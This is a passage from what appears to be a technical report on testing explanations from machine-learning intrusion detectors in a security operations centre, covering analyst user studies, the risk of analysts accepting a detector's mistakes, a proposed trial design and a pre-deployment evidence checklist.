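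Despite these problems, the comparison is worth making, because an explainer that never identifies a documented event won't help an investigator much, however faithful it is. The result belongs in a separate column from faithfulness, because averaging the two would hide cases where they differ.

### Whether explanations help analysts

An explanation can pass all these tests and still take too long to read or be too easy to believe. The practitioners interviewed in earlier studies disagreed about what would help them, so a SOC has to measure whether explanations help its own analysts.

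Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI assistant's recommendations: a confidence bar, a written reason of two or three sentences, a counterfactual panel ("if the source address were not on a threat list, …") and a hybrid, in which users could open a written reason beneath the confidence bar. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a background in IT security each judged whether 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation, were real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

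| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The confidence bar led to the fewest correct decisions. Counterfactuals improved accuracy but took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than written reasons, or about 38 minutes over 500 alerts. The hybrid and the counterfactual did not differ significantly in accuracy. Each style received only 96 judgements, so the gap between 78% and 82% is about four decisions. The study had no group without explanations, and Rajhans calls the resulting design guidelines preliminary.

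The study is less informative about over-reliance. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, but Rajhans doesn't report how often participants followed a wrong recommendation. The trust column comes from a questionnaire that Rajhans calls a measure of "trust calibration", but a high score shows that people trusted the assistant without showing whether they did so at the right times. The changed decisions are also hard to interpret without knowing how many were corrections.

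Measuring only the accuracy of analysts' decisions can miss over-reliance on the tool. Suppose a tool gives the right recommendation for 80 of 100 alerts and the wrong one for 20. Without explanations, analysts follow 70 of the right recommendations and reject 12 of the wrong ones, so 82 of their decisions are correct. With explanations, they follow 78 of the right ones and reject 4 of the wrong ones, which is also 82. But they now accept 80% of the tool's mistakes instead of 40%. If those mistakes are missed attacks, the explanations have made the SOC less safe.

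One way to limit this is to show evidence without recommending an answer. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests which information to look at and uses SHAP values to show the evidence for and against each type of intrusion. Thirteen people who weren't SOC analysts classified alerts from public intrusion datasets with and without it. When the assistant gave its suggestions once, at the start, their accuracy improved by 21.1% and they took 24% less time. When they exchanged suggestions with it over several rounds, the results were mixed. Participants received both the suggestions and the SHAP values, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the SHAP values. The assistant learned what to suggest from simulated analysts, so its suggestions may not match what experienced staff would want to see.

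A tool's popularity is even weaker evidence of a good explanation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant used in a real SOC. Analysts came to depend on it for routine alerts and, when it was down for maintenance, asked when it would be back. Yet one analyst, asked what would increase their trust in it, wanted to see how it had reached its conclusions.

Neither of the controlled studies used explanations from a graph neural network. The evaluations of PROVEX and ProvExplainer included no formal test with analysts, and PaGE-Link's human evaluators didn't work with security data. It is unclear whether anyone has run a controlled study of graph explanations with security analysts, so a SOC can't assume that the gains from confidence bars, written reasons and SHAP values would carry over to graph explanations.

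A SOC could run a small trial with closed alerts. Each analyst would see some alerts with only the score and the log, some with the explanation, and some with a random selection of events in the same layout. The random version helps show whether analysts benefit from the explanation's content or merely feel reassured by seeing a reason. The trial needs many alerts that the detector got wrong, including attacks that it scored low, because over-reliance can't be measured without them. It also needs more judgements than these studies had. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% correct with reasonable confidence takes roughly 900 independent judgements per version. A smaller trial can still reveal a large effect or an obvious problem, such as an explanation that takes analysts three minutes to read.

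### Minimum evidence before deployment

The numbers in this checklist are rules of thumb, not an industry standard.

| Check | Minimum evidence | If the evidence is missing or poor |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The software explains the score of the event that occurred, and records the baseline, the threshold and the method of removal | Correct the software before running other tests |
| Missing edges | The share of benign events that cross the threshold after random removals of 1%, 5% and 10% of their edges | Use realistic replacements or robust fidelity, and state which |
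| Fidelity+ and fidelity− | Both measures, with their formulas, on at least 100 alerts, with separate results for attacks, false alarms and common relation types | Don't present the listed events as reasons for the score |
| Random control | A clear advantage over many random selections with the same size and relation types | Show the events in order of time, without importance values |
| Scrambled weights | Different explanations for the trained detector and for several scrambled copies | Reject the method |
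| Repetition | The same top event in at least nine of ten runs, and the overlap between lists after retraining | Store the random seed and tell analysts that the ranking is uncertain |
| Documented attacks | The share of documented events that the explanation names, reported separately from faithfulness | Find out whether the explainer or the detector is at fault |
| Analysts | Accuracy, time and the share of the detector's mistakes that analysts accept, compared with the score and log alone | Keep the explanations for the engineers who maintain the detector |
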